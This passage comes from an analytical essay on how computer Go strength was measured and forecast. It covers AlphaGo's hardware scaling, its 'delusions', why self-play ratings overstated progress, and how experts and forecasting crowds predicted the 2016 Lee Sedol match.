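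Their most useful result for a forecaster was a comparison of networks of different sizes. The last column below converts each score against GNU Go into an Elo difference. "Filters" are the pattern detectors in each layer.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go | Elo relative to GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% | −580 |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% | +80 |
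| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% | +290 |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% | +500 |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% | +620 |

Every increase in size made the network stronger, and the gains had not stopped at twelve layers. Maddison and colleagues also found that the network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, which suggested that a larger network or longer training would help. Clark and Storkey thought the same about their own network.

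Both groups saw that the next step was to combine such a network with tree search. The expert's move was among the DeepMind network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time, so a search could ignore most legal moves and rarely miss a good one. When Maddison and colleagues added a search with 100,000 rollouts a move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games, a gain of about 325 points. Clark and Storkey wrote that such a program had strong potential to surpass existing ones. The DeepMind paper led Brundage to predict, a few weeks later, that the company would make progress on Go.

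These papers gave good reason to expect that the slowdown would end, but much less reason to expect a program at professional level within a year. Judging by the published results, a network combined with search would have played somewhere near the level of the best existing programs. Neither paper included a value network or used self-play to make its network stronger, and Clark and Storkey mentioned reinforcement learning only as one of several things to try.

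### Darkforest

In 2015, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu built a program called darkforest at Facebook. Its best network also had twelve layers, but it learned to predict the next three moves instead of one. It predicted the next move correctly only about two percentage points more often than the DeepMind network of 2014. But it won 72.6% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for the older network, an improvement of roughly 530 Elo points. Tian and Zhu point out that some moves matter far more than others, so a network's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will play.

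The program played publicly on KGS from 31 August 2015. Its first version settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan, the second at 2 dan and the third at 3 dan, all without search. With search, the program reached a stable 5 dan, and it came third in a KGS computer tournament in January 2016. A year earlier, Clark and Storkey had put their network at 4 to 5 kyu. Two people had gone from that level to that of the leading programs, which other programmers had taken many years to reach. They trained the networks in about two weeks on a single machine with four GPUs.

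Zen also improved. In January 2016, an experimental version called Zen19X briefly held a 7 dan rank on KGS, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Adding this as a seventh point hardly changes the forecast, and the line from 2009 onwards still reaches the top professionals in 2020. A line fitted to seven years of results shifts very slowly when the method changes, so a forecaster who only updated the graph would have missed most of what had happened since December 2014.

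In 2006, a forecaster who extrapolated from the previous six years would also have expected little progress, but Monte Carlo tree search raised programs by around ten grades over the next five years.

### AlphaGo Fan's strength on different hardware

Brundage argued in February 2016 that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs is weaker evidence of better methods than it seems, because DeepMind also had more computing power, more people and possibly better data. He recommended tracking several "states of the art", one for each level of resources. On this view, AlphaGo and Crazy Stone belong to different states of the art, because more than a dozen specialists developed AlphaGo with a very large computer, while a small team developed Crazy Stone with a modest one.

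DeepMind's tests allow a rough check on how computing power affected AlphaGo Fan's rating. Silver and colleagues ran the program on machines of different sizes, and Brundage read the range of ratings from their chart. The CPUs, which are ordinary processors, ran the search and the rollouts, and the GPUs ran the neural networks.

| Version | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest hardware | 48 | 1 | about 2,200 |
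| Standard single machine | 48 | 8 | about 2,900 |
| Distributed version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Largest hardware | 1,920 | 280 | well over 3,000 |

The rating of the standard single-machine version can be calculated from its games against the distributed version. The distributed version won 77% of them, which corresponds to a difference of 210 rating points.

Brundage rightly says that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. He also says that the smallest version would be only slightly above Crazy Stone, which DeepMind rated at 1,929. But its lead of about 270 points means it would win more than 80% of games against Crazy Stone, and the lead is larger than the gap between one amateur dan and the next. The smallest version's hardware was also unbalanced, since a single GPU had to evaluate positions for a search running on 48 CPUs.

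The returns from adding hardware fell quickly. Going from one GPU to eight added about 700 Elo points. The version that played Fan Hui used 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the eight-GPU version, but was only about 210 points stronger. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) similarly concludes from DeepMind's tests that exponential growth in hardware produced at best linear growth in Elo, so faster progress would have required better algorithms.

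The cluster therefore explains only a small part of AlphaGo's lead. On one machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen when it gave them four handicap stones. However, the cluster may well have determined how AlphaGo did against Fan Hui, because the single machine's rating was almost exactly the same as his.

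Giving the older programs more computing power would not have closed the gap. Grace collected tests in which doubling a Go program's computation added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer than 48 CPUs, so running it on 1,202 would have meant about five doublings. That might have raised its Elo rating to around 2,430, still nearly 500 points below AlphaGo on a single machine. This estimate is generous, because programs gain less from extra processors spread over many computers.

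Darkforest is a better comparison, because it used neural networks too. According to Brundage, its largest version had 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, although it had only 8 CPUs. It reached 5 dan, while single-machine AlphaGo was far ahead of Crazy Stone, which was 6 dan. Brundage wanted to see the two programs compared on equal hardware, which nobody had done. But darkforest had the advantage in GPUs, at least, so something else must account for much of the difference. The obvious candidates are AlphaGo's value network and its training by self-play, neither of which darkforest had.

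Brundage left out the hardware used for training, where DeepMind's advantage was clearer. DeepMind's policy network took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, or roughly 1,050 GPU-days, before self-play began. Darkforest's networks took about 56 GPU-days and Clark and Storkey's took 4. The chips were not identical, so these figures show only the rough scale.

Training data explains less of DeepMind's advantage. Brundage suspected that the KGS games might have helped DeepMind, but he had not checked what other groups used. Clark and Storkey trained one of their networks on 86,000 KGS games. Tian and Zhu had about 170,000 games, which they describe as public, slightly more than the 160,000 DeepMind used for AlphaGo.

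The effect of team size is harder to measure. Grace lists nine leading Go programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups, so AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people was far larger than usual. Some of them also knew Go and Go programs very well. A large team can try more ideas at once and build the software to run them on hundreds of processors, but no test shows how many Elo points the larger team added.

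Hardware and algorithms also depended on each other, so dividing the credit between them is misleading. Crazy Stone had no use for 176 GPUs because it had no neural networks to run on them, and AlphaGo's networks were too slow to be much help without GPUs. Similarly, processors kept getting faster before 2006, but Go programs could not benefit until their method changed.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

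Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took a very different view from Brundage. After DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, he wrote that AlphaGo had beaten the trend in computer Go by at least a decade, and he treated this as a sign that powerful AI might be closer than people thought. He was later sceptical of Brundage's more cautious reading. Yudkowsky credited the figure to DeepMind's researchers, but Silver and colleagues had reported only what people expected, not a trend in the programs' strength.

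AlphaGo was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, a gap of about five to eight amateur grades, depending on whether a grade is worth 230 points or 158. That jump equals five to eight years of progress at one grade a year, the faster rate seen after 2006, or eleven to sixteen years at the slower rate of 2009–2015. Yudkowsky's figure of a decade is therefore defensible if the slower rate was the real trend, but too high if the faster one was. Measuring from Zen19X's brief 7 dan rank instead of Crazy Stone's 6 dan would make the jump one grade smaller.

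The argument came up again in a 2025 online discussion, where someone claimed that Go programs had gone almost instantly from too weak to train against to far better than any human. A Go player replied that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing to qualify as professionals. Popular accounts go straight from a program that needed an eleven-stone handicap against a child in 1997 to the defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016, and leave out the years when programs were close to the best amateurs.

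The reply is right about those years, and the KGS ranks support it. AI Impacts makes a similar case over a longer period: it estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players. But slow progress over thirty years could still include a large jump near the end. Progress had slowed to about a quarter of a grade a year after 2011, and then one program gained at least five grades on its rivals. Playing strength therefore broke from its earlier trend, even if Yamashita's date was nearly right.

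Another argument in the 2025 discussion was that if there had been much money in computer Go, strong programs would have appeared earlier and the climb from amateur to champion would have taken longer. This agrees with Brundage's point about effort. Darkforest offers some support, since two people gained a lot from the new networks in a few months. A forecaster who knew this in late 2015 had good reason to prefer the earlier dates in the table of fitted lines, from 2016 to 2020, over 2028. The forecaster could not have learned from the KGS record that a much larger team was already at work, or that its program had beaten Fan Hui in October.

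## Estimating AlphaGo's strength before it met Lee Sedol

Unlike outside forecasters, DeepMind knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. But it still had to estimate how a later version would do in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, and it had little evidence of how AlphaGo played against humans.

### What the Fan Hui games could tell DeepMind

Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who worked on AlphaGo, called the games against Fan Hui the team's "anchor" in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). Those games had shown how strong the program was in October. He said the team went into the match in Seoul not knowing how strong it had become relative to a player like Lee.

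Even for October, the games against Fan Hui gave only a rough estimate of AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo won eight of ten, which at the usual 95% confidence level is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. In Elo terms, it could have been 40 points weaker than Fan Hui or more than 600 points stronger.

Lee's rating was 3,518 on goratings.org, the website from which DeepMind had taken Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. AlphaGo's rating of 3,140 was 378 points lower than Lee's, which gave it an expected score of about 10% per game. Because the sample was small, its expected score could have been anywhere from 2% to slightly above 50%.

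Professionals who studied the October games made nearly the same estimate, giving AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto article. That was reasonable for the version they had seen, but DeepMind used a different version in Seoul.

Both of Fan Hui's wins came in the fast games, which is weak evidence that AlphaGo was relatively better with more time. If AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have landed in the fast ones 22% of the time. Being better with more time would have helped AlphaGo in Seoul, where each player would have two hours.

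### Setting a date by the rate of progress

DeepMind had to arrange the match before it had the version of AlphaGo that would play it. In *David Silver*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver said the team used the program's rate of improvement to estimate when it would pass the best human, and set up the match on that basis.

Silver had been optimistic for much longer. Early in the project, team members bet on whether a neural network without search could beat a dan-level human player. A new colleague who played at that level lost to the network, and from then on Silver thought a world-champion-level program was inevitable.

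Published figures allow a rough version of the team's estimate. The network that DeepMind described in December 2014 was about 360 Elo points weaker than Pachi, and adding a simple search gained about 325. The combination was therefore close to Pachi's level, which DeepMind later rated at 1,298. By October 2015 AlphaGo was at 3,140, so it had gained about 1,800 points in ten months, or 180 a month. AlphaGo needed another 378 points to reach Lee's level, which would have taken about two months at the same pace or four at half the pace, and the match was five months away.

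Some of that gain came from steps that DeepMind could take only once, such as adding a value network, so a forecaster should have expected the pace to fall. But it could have fallen by more than half and AlphaGo would still have been level with Lee by March. Anyone could have done this calculation in February 2016, because both data points were public by then.

DeepMind improved AlphaGo further before it played Lee, using larger networks and training them for longer. The new version's value network learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself, whereas AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games played by the policy network alone. The new version also ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks, instead of 176 GPUs.

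In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaGo running on TPUs beat the version running on GPUs over 80% of the time. An 80% score corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. Adding that to AlphaGo Fan's rating gives 3,381, for an expected score of 31% against Lee. A gain of that size would have left AlphaGo the underdog even if it had fully carried over to human opponents, so the rest of its improvement had to come from better networks.

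### Delusions

The strongest evidence that the team was worried is footage of its preparations in the documentary *AlphaGo*. In one scene, a team member reports that the program won one game and lost one in an evaluation match. The loss, he says, would have made the team look "extremely foolish" in public. The team was alarmed by how the program had lost. The score itself was weak evidence of the program's strength, since a program that wins 80% of its games against an opponent will split two games about a third of the time.

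DeepMind had invited Fan Hui back as an adviser, and he played the program morning and afternoon to find its weak points. He found what he called a "big weakness". Another speaker in the film says the program understood most positions extremely well but had "tricky lumps of knowledge" that it understood very badly. In these areas it could mistake dead groups of stones for living ones, or the reverse. The team called these misjudgements delusions and found it hard to predict when one would start.

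A delusion is worse than an ordinary mistake because it lasts. A player who overlooks a capture usually notices one move later, but during a delusion the value network keeps evaluating the position wrongly, and the search keeps choosing moves that make sense only if that evaluation is right. Silver said on the podcast that delusions appeared in around one game in five and persisted for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human except when it had a delusion, and then, he said, "the opposite was true".

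The team ran out of time to fix the problem. In the film, one member suggests generating a whole new set of training data, then rejects the idea because there isn't time. The team planned to use a new version, number 18, only if it was significantly stronger, but some tests failed and had to be rerun, which delayed the evaluation by a day. The team then began to freeze the code, with delusions still "a realistic possibility for the match". Two engineers flew to Seoul with version 18 on a laptop. DeepMind later developed AlphaZero partly to get rid of these delusions, according to blogger Steve Hsu's (2020) summary of Silver's interview (this is not the Hsu who built Deep Blue).

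A weakness like this limits a program's results, however well it plays the rest of the time. If AlphaGo had a delusion in one game out of five and lost all of those games, it could score at most 80% against an opponent able to take advantage. That score corresponds to a rating 241 Elo points above the opponent's.

### Ratings from games between versions

After the match, DeepMind showed a chart that rated the Seoul version at about 4,500, roughly 1,360 points above the version that had played Fan Hui. Someone posted a photograph of the chart on a Go forum on 24 March 2016, in a thread called *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* The slide included a warning that the ratings came from self-play, but the speaker's head covered the word "self" in the photograph.

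Petr Baudiš, who wrote much of Pachi, said in the thread that results between versions of the same program always exaggerate its progress. A new version that beats the old one 75% of the time, he said, may score only 52% against an unrelated program. If the old version was evenly matched with that program, the new version's gain is 14 Elo points, not the 191 implied by its results against the old version. Baudiš expected the effect to be smaller for very strong programs, but said that nobody outside DeepMind knew enough to be sure.

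One reason for the exaggeration is that Elo ratings describe each player with a single number, so if A beats B by some margin and B beats C by another, A is expected to beat C by the sum of the two. This works reasonably well in a large pool of players with different habits. But two versions of AlphaGo consider mostly the same moves and judge most positions alike, so a small improvement in one can decide a large share of their games. The same improvement matters less often against a human, who plays differently from both.

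Related versions can also share a blind spot. Suppose an old version is exactly as strong as Lee. A new version has a delusion in one game in five and loses all of those games to Lee, but it wins 99% of the rest. Its score against Lee is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79%, a lead of about 230 Elo points. Against the old version it may score close to 99%, a lead of about 800 points, because the old version misjudges the same positions and cannot exploit them. Both figures are correct, but only the 230-point lead helps predict a match with Lee.

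A third reason is that training against earlier versions teaches a program to beat those versions in particular. According to a forum member's account of a press conference in May 2017, Silver said AlphaGo might have learned to exploit weaknesses in its predecessors that humans did not have. The account appears in a thread started by pookpooi (2017), *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*.

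DeepMind later lowered AlphaGo Lee's rating. In the May 2017 thread, pookpooi read a new chart as showing a rating of about 3,700, and in October DeepMind published a figure of 3,739, with AlphaGo Fan at 3,144. The estimated gap between the two versions had fallen from about 1,360 points to 595.

| Rating for the Seoul version | Lead over Lee (3,518) | Expected score per game | Chance of exactly 4–1 |
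|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 982 | 99.7% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 482 | 94% | 23% |
| 3,739 | 221 | 78% | 41% |

The middle row uses 4,000 because one forum member used that rating as a test case in the 2016 thread. He argued that a program rated 4,000 would probably have won 5–0, so AlphaGo did not look like a 4,000 player, "let alone 4500". He was right about 4,500, since a rating that high would make the actual result very surprising, but one lost game is much weaker evidence against 4,000.

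The 2017 calculation included the five games against Lee, however, so the agreement between 3,739 and the result in Seoul doesn't show that DeepMind could have estimated AlphaGo's strength before the match. AlphaGo's 80% score against Lee, who was rated 3,518, implies a rating of 3,759 on its own.

Another forum member, Robert Jasiek, drew too strong a conclusion from the same loss. He wrote that if version 18 had been much stronger than a 9 dan professional, it would not have lost any game to Lee. That would be true if the program played steadily, but a program can be far stronger than Lee in four games out of five and still lose the other because its play collapses.

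### The dispute over handicap stones

Along with the 4,500 rating, DeepMind reported in 2016 that the Seoul version won more than half its games against AlphaGo Fan when it gave it a handicap of three to four stones. In May 2017 Andy Okun reported in the American Go E-Journal that Silver had put the difference between the two versions at three stones.

Go players found these numbers hard to believe because the gap between a top professional and a weak one is usually much smaller than three stones. In a June 2016 thread, *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, one member called the comparison rather meaningless and said it did not show that the new version could give a top professional four stones. A member of the earlier thread proposed a better test, which was whether AlphaGo could give Fan Hui four stones.

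The apparent drop from "three to four" stones to "three" may be due to different komi rules. In DeepMind's published handicap tests, White kept the komi, so K stones were worth K − 1 free moves. Under the usual rules, White gives up komi, and K stones are worth K − ½ free moves. According to pookpooi, Silver said that the 2017 figures were for games without komi, so three stones meant 2.5 free moves. If the 2016 tests followed the published rules, three to four stones meant two to three free moves, which is consistent with the 2017 figure.

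Dividing the rating gain by 2.5 free moves gives a rough check on both ratings. The 2016 chart implies 544 Elo points per free move, and the later rating implies 238. In DeepMind's tests on older programs, a free move was worth 150 to 200 points, so the later rating fits much better. But a free move is worth more to stronger players, because they waste less of an advantage. Results from European tournaments suggest that one grade is worth about 100 Elo points at 1 dan and 220 at 6 dan, and it could be worth much more at AlphaGo's level. The handicap evidence therefore favours the lower rating without ruling out a higher one.

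The handicap stones between versions of AlphaGo are also an unreliable guide to how it would do against people. Okun reported Silver's warning that they did not necessarily convert into handicaps for humans. Professionals at the event suggested that AlphaGo's style was the reason. The program maximises its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so when it is ahead it gives up points for safety. An AlphaGo with a three-stone start does this from the opening, which gives the stronger version many chances to catch up. A professional might keep more of the same lead, so a three-stone gap between versions could be worth fewer stones against a human.

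### The show of fingers

Just before the match, everyone on the team held up one finger for each game they thought AlphaGo would win. Silver recalled on the podcast that there was "an amazing spread" in the answers.

If a team member held out the number of wins they thought most likely, each answer corresponds to a range of strengths. With independent games and a chance p of winning each one, the most likely number of wins in five is 6p, rounded down. (At p = 1 it is five.)

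| Fingers | AlphaGo's chance in each game | AlphaGo's rating compared with Lee's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 17% | more than 280 points lower |
| 1 | 17–33% | 120 to 280 lower |
| 2 | 33–50% | up to 120 lower |
| 3 | 50–67% | up to 120 higher |
| 4 | 67–83% | 120 to 280 higher |
| 5 | above 83% | more than 280 higher |

The evidence supported almost any of these predictions. Someone who relied only on the games with Fan Hui, which implied a 10% chance, should have held out a fist, while someone who took the self-play ratings at face value should have held out five fingers. One would expect this spread from people who weighed the same test results differently. "DeepMind expected to win" is therefore too simple a description of the team's view, although Silver did not say how many people held out each number.

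Silver himself predicted that AlphaGo would win 4–1. He reasoned that it would lose when it had a delusion and win otherwise, and that it had one in about a fifth of its games, so its chance of winning each game was p = 0.8. The chance of winning exactly four games is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.41, since the loss can come in any of the five games. The chance of 5–0 is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Adding 0.20 for 3–2 gives a 0.94 chance of winning at least three games and so the match.

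So on Silver's own assumptions, 4–1 was the most likely score, but its probability was below 50%. His reasoning much more strongly supported a forecast that AlphaGo would win the match. The next table shows how much the chances depend on the assumptions.

| Assumption | 5–0 | 4–1 | At least three wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every game | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 90% in every game (a delusion in one game in ten) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
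| 67% in every game (a delusion in one game in three) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Either 60% in every game or 100%, equally likely | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 80% until Lee wins a game, 50% afterwards | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The last two rows drop the assumption that the games are independent. In the fourth row, AlphaGo's average chance of winning a game is still 80%, but nobody knows whether Lee can exploit delusions, and the answer is the same for all five games. This was close to DeepMind's position, because it had estimated the rate of delusions without playing Lee. AlphaGo's chance of losing the match rises from 6% to 16%, and 4–1 becomes an unlikely score.

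In the fifth row, Lee learns from a win how to produce another delusion. AlphaGo could not adapt in return, because the team had frozen its code. Tests between versions could not measure this danger, since a program does not change its play between games unless somebody retrains it. Fan Hui's work as an adviser showed that a human could find a serious weakness by playing the program repeatedly, but he had many more than five games to do so. In October he had won one game on the first day and one on the last, which gives no sign that he was learning to beat it. Lee won the fourth game in Seoul and lost the fifth, so that match does not show whether a player could learn to beat AlphaGo within five games either.

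The rate of one in five is also uncertain, because counting delusions requires knowing when the program's evaluation is wrong, and the program evaluated Go positions better than its developers did. During the fifth game in Seoul, the team was convinced that AlphaGo was having another delusion. They realised only in the last few moves that its evaluation had been right.

### Statements before the match and memories after it

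The public statements from before the match contain no forecast that could be checked against the result. At the press conference on 8 March, Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, said, "The winner here, no matter who wins, is humanity", and Hassabis said that AlphaGo would not get tired or feel intimidated (Garlock, 2016, *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says*).

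Hassabis went a little further in private. In a video call shown in the film, Lee says the program that played Fan Hui did not seem quite at his own level, and asks how much it has improved. Hassabis replies that he can't say too much but that it has become "significantly stronger". Fan Hui, whom DeepMind had sworn to secrecy, told reporters before the match that Lee would face a much stronger machine than the one he had played. Both men were right, and their statements were a reason not to judge AlphaGo by its October games. But no one could tell from them whether AlphaGo had improved by 100 points or 600, and it needed nearly 400 to equal Lee.

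The film's scenes of worry are better evidence of what the team believed than any later interview, because they were filmed before anyone knew the result. The film-makers chose the scenes afterwards, and a team that fears defeat makes a better story. But details such as the failed tests of version 18 and the decision to stop trying to fix the delusions are hard to explain if the team was sure of winning.

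Soon after the final result, Maddison told the University of Toronto that internal tests had given the team confidence in its chances, but that the true test was to play someone of Lee's calibre. He also said that nobody had expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did after October. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepMind had simply calculated when it would win, although he may have meant people outside the company.

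Silver described the fingers and his own 4–1 forecast four years after the match, when everybody knew the score. People remember their correct forecasts better than their wrong ones, and a colleague who held out two fingers had less reason to mention it in an interview. This problem grows with time, and Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), for which Hassabis gave more than thirty hours of interviews, came out ten years after the match. Silver's explanation deserves more trust than most such memories because the film shows the team discussing delusions before the match, but the evidence for the rate of one game in five and for the 4–1 forecast is his own account.

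## Scoring the predictions made for the Lee Sedol match

People outside DeepMind knew even less about AlphaGo's strength in March 2016 than its developers did. They had to judge it from the games against Fan Hui, the research paper and DeepMind's challenge to Lee. Most Go players expected Lee to win easily, while forecasting-site users collectively made AlphaGo a modest favourite.

### What people predicted between January and March 2016

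When DeepMind announced on 27 January that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the journal Nature asked several people about the coming match. Their answers appear in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. She had first thought the challengers could have no idea how strong a top player was, but changed her mind after hearing more about the program. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had co-written the 2014 survey of computer Go, said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and thought it might beat the top players "within a year or two".

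Lee Sedol predicted on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to Youkyung Lee (2016), in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, he thought AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him in October and had not had enough time to improve. He said the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. His confidence seems to have been sincere, since he wrote in *8 years later* (2024) that he had expected "an easy victory".

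Other 9 dan professionals mostly agreed with him. Google DeepMind (2016) collected some of their opinions for a press release on the same day. Lee Changho and Ke Jie both picked Lee Sedol. Kang Dongyoon had gone through the Fan Hui games and found "huge mistakes" in standard sequences. He expected AlphaGo to win some games but lose the match, though he said that in Lee's place he would have been afraid of the result. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, said Lee would win easily if AlphaGo still played as it had in October, but that outsiders didn't know how much it had improved since then.

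Two computer Go researchers, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, reasoned similarly in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*. They reported that Go experts thought Fan Hui had led for much of the October match and that a player like Lee would have won comfortably. But DeepMind said its current program was much more powerful, and only DeepMind could test that, so they thought its optimism could "prove reliable".

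A Go forum ran a poll on the score. It now shows 113 votes, with 80 for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". Some of these votes came in after the games had started, as only 17 members had voted for AlphaGo when game 1 ended. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win*, congratulated the seven people who had correctly chosen 4–1 to AlphaGo. The poll now shows twelve votes for that score, so at least five people chose it after the match was over.

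The crowds on forecasting sites did better. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters, against an average of 160 for the site's older questions. On 8 March, the day before the first game, they collectively gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, a figure that had been fairly stable since early February. The crowd on Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. The Good Judgment page lists a "final" forecast of 98%, but the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo already led 2–0.

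Eliezer Yudkowsky later remembered superforecasters, the people with the best records on such sites, giving AlphaGo only about 20%. When others pointed to the figures of 65% and 64%, he replied that those covered everyone on the sites and he had meant only superforecasters. At least one superforecaster defended an even lower forecast, 8%, in a discussion on Good Judgment Open after an estimated 45 to 75 minutes of thought, but admitted that part of it was "playing the game". Extreme forecasts can help someone trying to come first in a ranking, since a forecaster who agrees with the crowd cannot get far ahead of it.

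Betting odds are harder to find. Members of the Go forum reported that BitBet, a Bitcoin betting site, was offering even odds, or about a 50% chance for each side. One member thought this was a bargain for anyone backing Lee, and another warned that the site seemed to have suspended payouts.

Brundage wrote in a Facebook comment on 1 March that AlphaGo had a 65% chance of winning. He also gave a 90% chance that the match would end 4–1 or 5–0, whichever side won. The comment was not public, but he repeated both figures on Twitter on 12 March, midway through the match.

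### Judging a changing program by old games

The professionals were probably right about the program they had studied. According to Cauwet and Teytaud, DeepMind's own engineers accepted that the October version would have lost to Lee. The professionals' main error was to assume that the program would be much the same in Seoul. That is natural for someone used to human opponents, because a top professional's games from five months ago are a good guide to how that player will do today.

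A simple calculation shows how much depended on this assumption. Suppose that AlphaGo either still had the 10% chance per game that professionals gave it, or had improved enough to win 80% of its games. If the games are independent, it wins the match less than 1% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. A forecaster who gives probability x to the second case should therefore give AlphaGo a chance of

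0.01 × (1 − x) + 0.94 × x.

If x is the probability that AlphaGo had improved substantially since October, x has to be about 0.69 to give AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and about 0.04 to give it a 5% chance. A confident prediction that Lee would win therefore required near certainty that AlphaGo had not improved much, which no one could establish by studying the October games.

The forum thread contained some evidence of how fast AlphaGo was improving. pookpooi pointed out that it had apparently been around British 3 dan in February 2015, by Hassabis's Go teacher's estimate, and around 9 dan in October. Uberdude replied that he expected diminishing returns but that nobody could say how much stronger it would be by March. He still expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1.

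DeepMind's decision to play was also evidence of AlphaGo's strength, since DeepMind could choose when to issue the challenge. Lee Changho said DeepMind must have thought it had a chance, but he still picked Lee Sedol to win. Schaeffer looked to chess, where a machine took eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. That was a reasonable precedent, but AlphaGo had just improved far faster than chess programs did in the 1990s.

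Another member of the forum, CutFirstThinkLater, saw most of this before the match. He wrote that professionals were underestimating AlphaGo because they relied on the Fan Hui games and on older programs, and didn't understand how AlphaGo worked. He also argued that a close match was unlikely. The best humans are close in strength because they are near the same biological limit, but that limit doesn't apply to a machine, and in Go a small advantage in strength wins most games. He thought 4–1 to Lee was the most likely score and 5–0 to AlphaGo the second most likely. Brundage's 90% for a lopsided score fits the same argument, since he thought human players occupy only a narrow band of the possible range of ability.

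### The five games

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that the fighting was complicated and the two sides were level throughout. The win ruled out a 5–0 result for Lee, which 28 people in the forum poll had chosen. It should also have changed the minds of people who expected Lee to win 4–1. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that AlphaGo was strong enough to have an 80% chance of winning each game, and a 90% chance that it was weaker and had only a 10% chance. The first win would raise the probability that AlphaGo was the stronger player from 10% to 47%, because the stronger version would win a game eight times as often as the weaker one. A second win would raise it to 88%.

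AlphaGo won again the next day, and its move 37 in that game became famous. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which gives the opponent more territory along the side, and some commentators thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The stone later helped AlphaGo win the game. Move 37 showed that a professional's surprise was weak evidence of a bad move, though some of the "huge mistakes" Kang found in the October games may have been real.

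Michael Redmond, an American commentator and 9 dan professional, said AlphaGo had always been strong in the middle and end of the game and now played the opening just as well. Before the match, Ke Jie had said, "AlphaGo can't beat me" (China Daily, *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup*, 2016). After game 2 he admitted he had underestimated the program (The News Nigeria, *Man v Machine*, 2016). After the match he again believed he could win, though he thought his chances were shrinking as the program learned. A later version of AlphaGo beat him 3–0.

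In January Silver warned that humans have "a lot of tricks up their sleeve" that DeepMind could not train against. Lee tried one in game 3, testing a known weakness of Go programs. In a ko, the players could keep recapturing a single stone from each other forever, so the rules forbid taking it back at once. A player must first move elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Programs had historically played badly when two ko fights were going on at the same time, and Lee, who was losing, managed to create that situation. AlphaGo handled it correctly and won the match.

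By then some forecasters were overestimating AlphaGo instead. Before game 3, Metaculus opened a question, *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining*. The combined forecast from 73 people was 25%, which implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance of winning each game. If AlphaGo's chance had been 80% per game, Lee would have had a 49% chance of winning at least one of the three.

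Lee won game 4. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee played a brilliant move in the centre at move 78. AlphaGo answered with a mistake but still rated itself as the winner. Its estimated chance of winning then fell sharply, and it began to play strangely. Silver had predicted 4–1 because of this kind of delusion. It also showed that the professionals had been right to suspect serious weaknesses in the program's play, even though most of them had picked the wrong winner.

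In game 5 AlphaGo seemed to make a similar mistake at move 48, and its developers wrongly feared another delusion. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, and Hassabis tweeted about its comeback from an "initial big mistake", as quoted in Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016). In his blog post about the game, he wrote more carefully that the move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. The developers could misread a position even with the program's own evaluation in front of them, so professionals who had only the moves of five October games were much less able to judge AlphaGo.

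### What the Brier scores show

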